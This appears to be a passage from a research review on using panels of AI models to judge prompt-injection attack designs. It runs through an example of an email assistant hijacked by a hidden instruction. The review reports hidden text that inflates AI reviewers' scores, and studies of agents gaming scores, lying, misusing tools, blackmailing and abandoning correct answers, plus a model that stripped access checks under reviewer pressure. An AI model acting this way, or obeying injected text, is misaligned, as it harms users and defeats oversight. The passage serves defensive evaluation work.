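| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
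| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 looks slightly easier to attack than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough to count an attempt, but three times harder if all five must agree. The unanimous rule in effect gives a veto to Gemini 3.8 Flash, by far the strictest judge. It agreed with the others on only 53% to 59% of attempts, while the other four agreed with one another on 81% to 89%. Nobody has checked these votes against human labels at scale, so the table doesn't show which rule is best.

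### When reviewers read the same thing

Reviewers can also make the same error because they all read the same misleading material. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six small open models label content as safe or unsafe. The models then labelled it again after reading a message in which six invented peers either abstained or all gave the wrong answer. The models' majority vote flagged 43% of harmless items as unsafe when the peers abstained, and 100% when the peers called those items unsafe.

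The average reviewer's false-alarm rate had risen from 56.5% to 87.5%, and at that level voting makes the result worse, as in the 40% example above. Reviewers were also much easier to push towards "unsafe" (75% switched) than towards "safe" (17%). A smaller test on proprietary models gave very mixed results, so a panel of leading models might resist this pressure better. Still, a brief for the email attack that mentions an earlier "critical" rating could push every reviewer in the same direction.

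Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar conformity among agents that run on the same model. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic concludes that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others in the same situation will probably make it too.

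Discussion among models doesn't reliably solve this. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were split among them. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other Claude models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents either kept their own facts to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

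A review panel could fail in the same way if only one reviewer has read in the documentation that the email assistant asks before sending. That is another reason to give every reviewer the same complete facts.

Anthropic compared two ways of using agents to search for software flaws. In the first, a group of 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look in 15 open-source projects. In the second, agents worked alone on assigned locations. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group used about four times as much text, and roughly half its findings lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Inside those areas, the two methods used about the same amount of text per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, even though the model was the same. These results suggest that a review panel would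 benefit from giving its reviewers different jobs, with one examining the assistant's permissions and another looking for ways to leak mail without sending any.

### Mixed panels or repeated runs of one model?

The best argument for mixing models is that they notice different things. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) searched software for security flaws using 24 combinations of model and settings, running each twice. Together the combinations found 265 confirmed flaws, while the best one, which used GLM-5.3, found 160. Of the 265 flaws, 38 were each found by only one model. Some of the gap between 265 and 160 comes from extra effort, since the larger total took 48 runs and the smaller took two.

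*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, testing ten inexpensive models on 95 known flaws that an AI system had discovered. Four runs of the best model found 65 of the flaws, and one run from each of the top four models found 68 on average. The difference is small, and the researchers picked the top four after seeing the results. The saving was clearer. Twelve runs split among three cheaper models found 70 flaws for $66, while the four runs of the best model cost $128. The benchmark didn't count false alarms, which a larger mix of models would probably increase.

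Mixed panels can also do better at choosing a single answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a vote among models from different developers picked the right solution to 56.7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 36.7% for a vote among repeated answers from one model. There were only 30 problems, so the difference is six problems. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

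Liu's explanation is that independent models rarely make the same mistake in mathematics, so their wrong answers differ and the right one gets the most votes. The models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem, but they did on 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of the questions in a broader multiple-choice test. This is a problem for yes-or-no threat assessments, because every model that is wrong gives the same answer. It would be better to ask reviewers for the exact step at which the email attack fails, since five models that are guessing are less likely to name the same step.

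The main evidence against mixing models comes from *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which one model combined six draft answers into a final one. The final answers won 65.7% of comparisons on an instruction-following test when the strongest model wrote all six drafts, and 59.1% when six different models wrote them. The strongest model had scored 53.1% alone and the other five only 25% to 44%, so the mixture included much worse drafts. These are old models and the task was writing rather than review, but the result is a warning against adding a weak reviewer for the sake of variety.

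Asking the same model repeatedly is of limited help because its votes often share the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five Qwen3 votes are equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent votes, and five MiniMax votes to at most about 1.4.

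These results conflict less than they seem to, because a search can succeed when only one reviewer notices the calendar leak, whereas in a vote the other four can overrule that reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Combining models also helped little in severity scoring, where even trained combinations of six models' CVSS grades barely beat the best model. A sensible panel for attack designs would use several capable models to list possible problems, then settle each one by checking the facts instead of counting votes.

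### Reading a unanimous verdict and a dissent

Unanimous agreement is some evidence that the models are right. In Kohli's main test, the nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. But the unanimous answers were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent.

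Agreement among models is weaker evidence that they are right when the question is harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. These answers were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three ordinary exams and 79% of the time on a test written for experts. Reviewing an unfamiliar agent with an untested defence may be more like the expert test. Agarwal's reviewers were unanimously wrong about a flaw that did not exist and also about one that did.

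In the medical study, telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning sign, but most of the wrong answers did not change. For the email attack, the equivalent would be to show the panel a log of the assistant refusing a similar message, or the setting that requires a click before sending, and then ask again.

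Agreement between repeated runs of one model mainly shows that its verdict is stable. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code five times. Of the reported flaws that Snyk's own scanner also reports, 85% appeared in every run, compared with only 14% of the models' other reports. About half of those other reports appeared just once. Some of the other reports may be real flaws that the scanner misses. Repetition is therefore an easy way to spot reports that a model produces more or less at random, but it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

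A dissent is a reason to look again, but it doesn't show which side is right. On about 14% of the Colombian law questions, the majority was wrong and at least one model was right, so a team that discards minority views will lose some correct ones. The reason for a dissent matters more than the number of reviewers on the other side. Suppose four reviewers predict that the email assistant will forward private mail, and the fifth predicts that it won't because it can't send anything without a user's click. Someone can check the assistant's settings to see whether a click is required.

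## Do further rounds of review and revision make the verdict more accurate?

A further round of review seldom makes a verdict much more accurate unless it adds something new, such as a fact about the agent, a test result or a more capable reviewer. Most of the evidence comes from planted errors in software documents, exam questions and scientific papers. No published experiment appears to have put attack designs through repeated review and then run the attacks, so the effect on threat assessments could be larger or smaller than this evidence suggests.

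A "round" can mean a new review of the same email attack, a discussion among reviewers who have read one another's verdicts, or a review of the attack after its designer has revised it. Staged reviews often combine all three, but each can fail in a different way.

### Reviewing the same text again

Agarwal cited work by Song to support starting reviewers in a fresh session, but Song has since corrected some of it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. The same model then checked each text for the errors three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The table gives the F1 scores.

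| How the model reviewed the text | F1 |
|---|---|
| In a fresh session, with only the text | 28.6% |
| Once, in the session that produced it | 27.1% |
| In a fresh session, with the text and the original request | 23.8% |
| Twice, in the session that produced it | 21.7% |

Only the fresh review's lead over the repeated one is statistically significant. Song first reported a significant lead over all three alternatives, but then noticed that most of the findings in one run of self-reviews also appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. He couldn't confirm that the model had written those findings, so he dropped the run, and two of the three leads were no longer significant.

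Even the remaining result varied between runs. The fresh review scored 37.2% in the first run but only 23.7% in the third, level with the repeated review. The fresh sessions also answered in English while the others answered in Korean, which may have affected both the reviews and the scoring. Starting a new session takes almost no effort, so it is still sensible for a second look, but a team shouldn't expect much from it.

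In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song used the same 30 texts to measure what a second round adds. All the reviews ran in fresh sessions. In two conditions, the reviewer wrote questions after the first round, and in one of these it also received answers from a model playing the author. The figures are averages per text.

| Review | Planted errors found, of 5 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
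| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two rounds, with the reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Two rounds, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Two rounds, the second without any earlier material | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the second round found 0.37 new errors per text and raised 3.24 new false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each error. Song's explanation is that once a reviewer has found the easy errors, pressure to report something leads it to invent problems. In a pilot with ten texts, a third round lowered F1 again, from 0.270 to 0.216.

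The scoring makes second rounds look somewhat worse than they are. Song pooled the findings from both rounds and counted repeated reports of the same error against the reviewer, although a team could delete the duplicates. Without the duplicates, the F1 calculated from the table's averages is about 0.41 for one round and 0.35 for two rounds with no shared material, so the gap shrinks by nearly half. The scoring also counts a correct report of a flaw that wasn't planted as a false alarm.

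The purpose of the review determines whether nine false alarms are too many. A team may gladly check nine bad suggestions if the second round also reveals that the email assistant can leak data through a calendar invitation. The same round would be harmful if the team just counted the objections and concluded that the attack was weak.

The questions and answers caused another problem, which Song calls review target drift. Reviewers began to criticise the author's answers instead of the text. In one pilot case, three of four new findings were about the answers. Telling reviewers to ignore mistakes in the answers reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per text. If the designer of the email attack answers a reviewer's questions, reviewers in the next round should see a design updated with the useful facts, but not the conversation.

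Song got his best result, an F1 of 0.393, by running three separate reviews and keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of them. This was barely better than a single review and took three times as much computation.

A second round of review may help more if a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of the same texts. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, missing 65. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair (52.4% against 56.6% on the 29 texts where all the reviews worked), so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

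The benefit also depended on the kind of text. On code, Claude's fresh reviews scored higher than any outside model's, but on the tutorials every outside model beat every form of review by Claude. An attack design is more like a tutorial than like code, which is a modest reason to have one developer's model review a design written by another's.

In about 7% of their false alarms, outside reviewers claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because they had never encountered it in training. A reviewer could reject an attack on a recently released agent for the same reason. Song also found that the outside reviewers labelled 54.7% of their false alarms major or critical, compared with 70.0% of their correct findings. A team that checks only findings labelled major or critical will still check many false alarms and miss some real errors.

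### Letting reviewers discuss their verdicts

In a debate, models first answer separately, then read one another's answers and reasons and answer again. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three models on samples of 100 questions from three standard tests. The groups were ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and each debated for two rounds. The table compares each group's majority vote before and after the debate.

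| Test | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA, on everyday knowledge | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| MMLU, on academic subjects | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| GSM8K, on school mathematics | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that debate helps most when a strong model joins weaker ones that can follow its reasoning. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 on mathematics, while two Llamas and one Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every test. Even when debate makes a group more accurate, the group may still be less accurate than its best model alone. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU but reached only 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

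When models changed their answers, they moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong.

Mathematics may have fared better because a model can rework a calculation to see who is right. Reviewers of the email attack can similarly look up whether the assistant needs a click before sending. But they have nothing to consult when they disagree about whether it would obey the hidden instruction, so the most persuasive reviewer may win.

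In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking for longer. They ran debates among three copies of the same model, using three small open models in turn. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common with debate than in the control.

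Batra and colleagues also estimated that, after repeated debate, three agents were worth roughly one independent opinion. A unanimous verdict after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same verdict from reviewers who have not discussed the design, even though it looks more settled.

The reasons that models give for changing their minds can also be misleading. The researchers stopped models just after they had read the others' messages and made them answer at once. For one Qwen model, 65.4% of the answers that changed in debate had already changed before the model wrote any reasoning, compared with 22.3% in the control condition. A reviewer's careful explanation for its new verdict on the email attack may therefore be a justification it wrote after changing its mind.

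*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories of debate that seem to conflict. In one, agents treat one another's answers as evidence about a shared underlying idea, and under certain conditions they can do better than the original vote. In the other, each agent shifts towards the answers its neighbours give most often, and debate doesn't raise expected accuracy.

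The second kind of debate doesn't help, as a simplified example shows. Suppose three reviewers put the chance that the email attack works at 90%, 60% and 30%, and each then moves to the group's average. All three now say 60%, but the average is the same as before because nobody has learned anything about the assistant.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that debate beats voting only if some agent proposes the right answer and the group can recognise it. Discussion in a review panel is therefore most useful when reviewers exchange facts that others can check, such as a line in the assistant's settings. A team should also save each reviewer's first verdict, because a lone dissenter may drop a sound objection during discussion.

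### Revising the design to satisfy the panel

Revision can improve an attack design. If reviewers point out that the email design omits whether the assistant can send mail, adding this fact lets them judge the design more accurately. But the designer can also raise the score by describing the same attack more confidently, or by removing a limitation that the reviewers disliked. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

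This can happen without anyone cheating. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that merely selecting among outputs can exploit an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a designer writes eight equally good versions of the email attack, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest score will be about 0.7 points too high on average, so keeping the top-scoring version looks like progress even though the attack is no better.

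The clearest experiments concern scientific papers, where researchers can change the writing while holding the evidence fixed. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a model revise papers for up to eight rounds using feedback from an AI reviewer. The revising model could rewrite the framing and discussion but not the experiments, figures or numerical results. The benchmark had more than 500 papers, and three models served as reviewers.

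| Reviewer model | Score before, of 10 | Score after | Papers that gained at least a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Review scores rose by an average of 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Luck in choosing the best version could explain only about a quarter of a point, because the reviewers' scores for the same paper varied little. In a smaller comparison, a revising agent that was not told to game the review gained 0.90 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5. An honest designer who keeps responding to feedback may therefore also end up with an inflated score.

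Revisions added to a paper's apparent strengths more reliably than they explained away criticism. The reviewers saw greater strengths after 86.1% of rounds but judged the weaknesses more severe after 31.6%. In some rounds, the overall score rose while the criticism became harsher. Someone who looks only at the score for the email attack could miss a new, more serious objection in the text of the review.

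Yang and colleagues describe the revisions as changes of presentation only, but their own check casts doubt on this. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and judged that only 20 pairs had kept the same scientific content. The experimental set-ups were almost unchanged, while the conclusions and main claims differed most. The researchers see this as consistent with unchanged science, but a stronger claim based on the same evidence is still a change of content, and a reviewer should have noticed that the evidence didn't support it. Revising an attack design could similarly change "the assistant may forward the message" to "the assistant forwards the message" without a new test.

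*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that wording alone affects a reviewer's scores. Kaneko changed only the papers' abstracts and used the reviewer's scores to guide each new version. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score for papers written for one conference rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model did the rewriting. Ordinary paraphrasing raised it only to 4.6. Human raters thought the guided versions kept the original meaning about as well as the ordinary paraphrases did.

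The effect is sometimes weaker. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) put 984 papers through ten rounds of automated review and revision. They report higher overall scores for only 36% of the papers, even though the same model served as both reviewer and editor.

Ordinary revision raises scores too, and it is hard to tell how much of the rise is deserved. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), one revision based on AI reviews raised average scores by 0.30 points for papers written by models and 0.36 for papers written by people. In *HLER* (2026), which describes an automated system for economic research, the average overall score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over two or three revisions. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. Reviewers had often asked for extra checks of the results, so some of the improvement was probably real.

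Scoring clarity and feasibility separately would help with attack designs as well. If a revision makes the email attack easier to understand without adding a fact or changing the attack, only the clarity score should rise. The team can ask the designer to list any added facts and changes to the attack with each new version, and treat a rise in the feasibility score as suspect if nothing on the list explains it.

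It also helps to get the final verdict from a model that did not guide the revisions. When Yang and colleagues gave some of the revised papers to a different reviewer model, the average gain fell from 1.42 to 0.88 points. The outside reviewer removed some of the inflation, but far from all of it.

### Text that sways the reviewer

A submission can also influence its reviewers directly. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) took 100 conference papers and added hidden text telling AI reviewers to ignore weaknesses and raise their scores. Across five older reviewing models, the average rating rose from 5.72 to 7.33 out of 10. The increase ranged from 0.31 points for a specialised reviewing model to 4.26 for an early Gemini model.

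The researchers then trained a model to write more effective text and tested that text on newer reviewers, using 300 papers. Ratings rose by 2.26 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.17 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 with GPT-5.4. With the added text, Gemini 3 Flash recommended 84.1% of the papers that deserved rejection, up from 19.9%. For GPT-5.4, the most resistant of the three, the figure rose from 32.7% to 51.6%.

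Using several reviewers did not prevent this. On 140 papers, the standard deviation among four ratings from the specialised model fell from 0.88 to 0.09, and all four reviewers typically gave the same passing score. Their written comments stayed as varied as before. These papers may not be typical, because a defence later worked on them, but they suggest that sudden agreement among reviewers' scores can be a warning sign.

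Defences helped only partly. Without hidden text, the specialised model accepted 30.1% of papers that deserved rejection. One trained attack raised this rate to 48.3%, and Xin and colleagues' defence lowered it to 38.2%. The rate was 10.6% with a ready-made detector, but the detector led to the rejection of 88.1% of papers that deserved acceptance.

Attack designs pose this problem even when the designer is honest, because a design for a prompt injection may quote the instruction meant to mislead a language model, and the reviewer is also a language model. For example, an instruction telling the email assistant that the user has already approved a transfer might persuade the reviewer that the need for approval isn't an obstacle to the attack.

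A team can reduce this risk by replacing the instruction with a neutral description of its purpose. Reviewers can still judge whether a path leads from the incoming message to an outgoing one, though not whether the exact wording would work. Models are poor at predicting that anyway, and a safe test is a better way to find out. If a reviewer needs the exact wording, the team can compare its verdict with one from a reviewer who has seen only the description.

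Subtler cues can matter too. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) examines how the words around code affect models' judgements of whether it is vulnerable. A model might be less likely to report a flaw if the code is attributed to a long-time contributor, and more likely if it is attributed to a newcomer. The equivalent for attack designs would be a remark that a senior researcher wrote the attack, and a brief can leave that remark out.

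### A safeguard lost in revision

Reviewers with different priorities can also push a revision in a harmful direction. Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* gives the company's own account of two trials, which were too small to estimate how often either result would occur. In the first trial, a model wrote a function that let administrators delete database records, and six reviewer agents commented on it over several rounds. Its initial version did not check who was making the request, but the model added the missing checks after reviewers objected.

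After the next review, five of the six reviewers were satisfied. The sixth, which had to make sure that the code did only what the specification asked for, reported the access checks as a serious fault because the specification didn't mention them. The model then removed the checks, which left the function open to anyone on the network. Contrast Security blames the process for giving the model an unranked list of complaints with no rule for settling conflicts between them.

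Something similar could happen to the email attack. If a reviewer complains that the confirmation click makes the design unconvincing, the designer might delete the click from the description. The next panel would rate the attack as more feasible, but the description would no longer match the real assistant. The facts about the agent should therefore stay fixed between rounds unless somebody has confirmed that they were wrong.

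The company's second trial is closer to design review, because the reviewers read specifications before anyone had written code. Four reviewers examined six specifications, four with deliberate flaws and two intended as secure controls. They flagged all six, and one of the control findings was a real gap that the company had missed.

Contrast Security concludes that reviewing specifications works well and is the cheapest way to catch security defects. That may be true, but the trial shows only that the reviewers can find flaws in written specifications. It leaves open whether they can recognise a sound design, because a panel that objected to every document would have produced the same result.

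### When to stop and when to call a human

No experiment has established the right number of rounds for reviewing attack designs. A reasonable default is one round of separate reviews, followed by another only if there is something new to review, such as a correction to the description of the assistant, a real change to the attack or a test result. Asking the same reviewers to look again because the team feels unsure is likely to produce more objections without making the verdict more reliable.

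If reviewers disagree about something the team can settle by checking the settings or running a safe test, the team should do that before starting another round. Contrast Security recommends bringing in a human if reviewers still disagree after two or three rounds. The company's trials are too small to justify that exact limit, but Yang and colleagues also saw most of their score gains in the first few rounds. There is therefore little reason to continue longer.

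Reviewers may agree because they copied one another or responded to the same misleading text, so agreement isn't always a reason to stop. A human should step in if a score rises with no change to the attack or the evidence, if a split panel suddenly becomes unanimous, or if a revision removes a safeguard or a stated limitation. They should start with the original design and the reviewers' first verdicts, because the latest version may no longer contain the objection that mattered.

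## Do models misjudge how vulnerable they and similar models are?

Models misjudge their own weaknesses, usually by underestimating them. Their predictions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI agents in general and seem to draw on little private information. Models also misjudge agents in general, sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how safe they are, and are probably a little lenient towards their own output. Nobody appears to have measured these errors with attack designs. The evidence comes from models' predictions about ordinary tests and their verdicts on finished responses.

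Suppose the email assistant runs on a Claude model, and the review panel consists of that model, another Claude model and a GPT model. The assistant's own model might wrongly predict that it would never obey the hidden instruction. All three models might overestimate how well any agent resists such instructions. Or the two Claude models might judge the attack accurately when the target is a GPT model but underestimate it when the target is Claude. A reviewer from another developer could help correct this bias towards Claude, but not an error that every model makes about agents.

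### Do models know their own behaviour?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, gaming a scoring system, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing a customer over to a human, and blackmail and similar acts by an agent whose goals are threatened. They tested 12 models from six developers, counting three leading models twice because each ran with and without extra reasoning.

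Each evaluation had several conditions. In the test of disputed answers, for example, each condition was an academic subject. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject, then asked the model how often it would do so and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measured rates, and 0 means they don't help identify which conditions are riskier. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject, so its predictions couldn't be used to tell which subjects were riskier.

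The table gives averages over all the models and evaluations. A negative error means that the predicted rates were too low.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | −19 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | −7 |
| Model's answer about itself, from the exact test items | 0.24 | −9 |
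| Model's answer about AI agents in general, from the exact items | 0.28 | −2 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the exact items | 0.35 | −8 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | −1 |

Seeing the exact items raised the correlation for self-predictions from 0.04 to 0.24, but this increase may not reflect self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the same items and asked what capable AI agents in general would do, the correlation was 0.28. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so asking about agents in general worked at least about as well as asking the models about themselves.

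The generic question is the key control because a prediction about a model can be right without drawing on any knowledge of that model. Suppose a model predicts that it is more likely to break a rule when the user keeps insisting. If most models behave this way, anyone who knows how AI agents usually behave could make the same correct prediction. A model would have shown knowledge specific to itself only if its predictions were more accurate when it was asked about itself than when it was asked the generic question.

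Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Models' answers about themselves correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). The average of the other models' answers also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answer did, though this is weaker evidence because averaging removes some random error.

Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a record of their own past results, which raised the correlation to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the same models' behaviour from the same records. In another test, models did no better with their own records than with another model's. A team that has already tested the email assistant should therefore show the results to its most capable reviewer, even if that isn't the model the assistant runs on.

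The test items seem to have mattered more than an explanation of the test. When the researchers described in detail how they measured a behaviour but withheld the items, predictions were no better than with a short description. A long account of how the team will test the email attack probably can't replace the message itself, which is a reason to show at least one reviewer the exact wording, despite the risk that it will sway the reviewer.

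How much a model could predict about itself in particular depends on the behaviour. On the knowledge test, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, because models do badly on the same academic subjects. On the airline test, about 97% was. The poor self-predictions on the airline test are therefore more informative, because there was much more model-specific behaviour to predict. However, the final test had only seven airline conditions, and the models were given only the opening of each conversation, so some of the failure may come from the difficulty of predicting a long exchange.

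More capable models did not give clearly more accurate self-reports. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had a correlation only 0.02 higher than those from smaller models. The uncertainty range for this difference was −0.12 to 0.17, so a real improvement is possible. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, and the gains did not extend broadly to other kinds of question.

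### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general mainly makes its answer more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant misbehaviour, models working from a description put their own rates 15 percentage points below those of agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they had the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, models rated themselves higher than agents in general, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever they were the subject.

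Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their tests of predictions made beforehand. One of those predictions, that models would understate how often they acted in the ways tested, held on all eight evaluations it covered.

Models asked about themselves usually seem to state a policy, such as "I would not", while models asked about AI agents in general usually seem to estimate a frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was asked about agents in general. If the email assistant's own model answers that it would not forward private mail, it may be describing the rule it is supposed to follow, but the team needs to know how often it would break that rule.

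Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly can strengthen a model's denial that it would do it. When the researchers told models that gaming the score meant choosing a wrong answer for points, a small Gemini model's average prediction of how often it would do so fell from 75% to zero, and a small DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. A brief for the email attack should therefore describe the action neutrally, for example as sending a message to an outside address, without calling it a serious betrayal of the user.

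The generic question gets less flattering answers, but not reliably more accurate ones. It was more accurate with short descriptions (0.16 against 0.04), but that advantage disappeared when the description never addressed the model as "you". The conditions also ranked differently under the two questions, so subtracting 15 points from a generic answer would not reproduce the answer a model gives about itself.

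### Mistakes about AI agents in general

Asking models about agents in general removes some of the flattery, but their answers can still be very inaccurate. The next table shows the predicted rate of misbehaviour minus the measured rate, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the models expected more misbehaviour than occurred.

| Behaviour | Itself, from a description | Agents in general, from a description | Itself, from exact items | Agents in general, from exact items |
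|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer | −8 | +5 | −9 | −1 |
| Gaming a scoring system | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
| Breaking an airline's rules | −12 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | +15 | +28 |
| Blackmail and similar acts by an agent | −33 | −17 | −33 | −18 |

Models working from descriptions greatly overestimated how often agents in general would game a score, but underestimated it once they saw the items. Their error about lying shifted in the opposite direction. No fixed correction would have worked for both behaviours, or even for one behaviour both with and without the items.

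Tool misuse is probably the closest of these behaviours to a successful attack on an agent. In that evaluation, the agent faces increasing pressure to use a forbidden tool when a safe one is available. Models underestimated how often agents would give in, even when they had the exact opening material. This suggests that a panel could be too confident that the email assistant will resist. However, errors on the airline test were small, and none of the evaluations measured prompt injection. Pressure from a demanding user or a difficult situation may not affect an agent the same way as an instruction hidden in an email.

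The measured behaviour of other models was the best overall predictor of the target's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.53. A team could therefore try the email attack on several similar assistants and use the results as a first guess. On the airline test, however, the correlation was −0.09, so other models' results were no help. In the contests Jain and colleagues ran, successful attacks also rarely worked on another model, so a team will probably still need to test the target itself.

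Even a test can give misleading results if it only resembles the real situation. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios and measured how the target behaved in them. The correlation with behaviour in the original tests averaged only 0.14. For blackmail and similar acts it was 0.56, but it fell to 0.27 when the model writing the scenarios could see the original material. The model then copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the dilemma that had led agents to misbehave. Testing a safe version of the email attack could mislead for a similar reason if the dummy message looks right but gives the assistant no reason to obey.

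### Predicting refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports much better self-prediction. Gondil gave four models 300 requests on sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with paraphrases of each. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh session, and Gondil compared the two results. Prediction accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

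A model overrates its own resistance if it predicts a refusal and then complies, and underrates it if it predicts compliance and then refuses. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, so Gondil used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a bias towards one answer.

The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had correctly predicted a refusal. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly predicted one, so in this study a false alarm means overrated resistance. Sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c, are

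d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 95% gives 1.645 and 10% gives −1.282. A model with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10% therefore has

d′ = 1.645 − (−1.282) ≈ 2.93

c = −½ × (1.645 − 1.282) ≈ −0.18

A d′ of 2.93 is high, since 0 would mean the model couldn't tell the requests it would refuse from those it would answer. The negative c means the model leans slightly towards predicting refusal.

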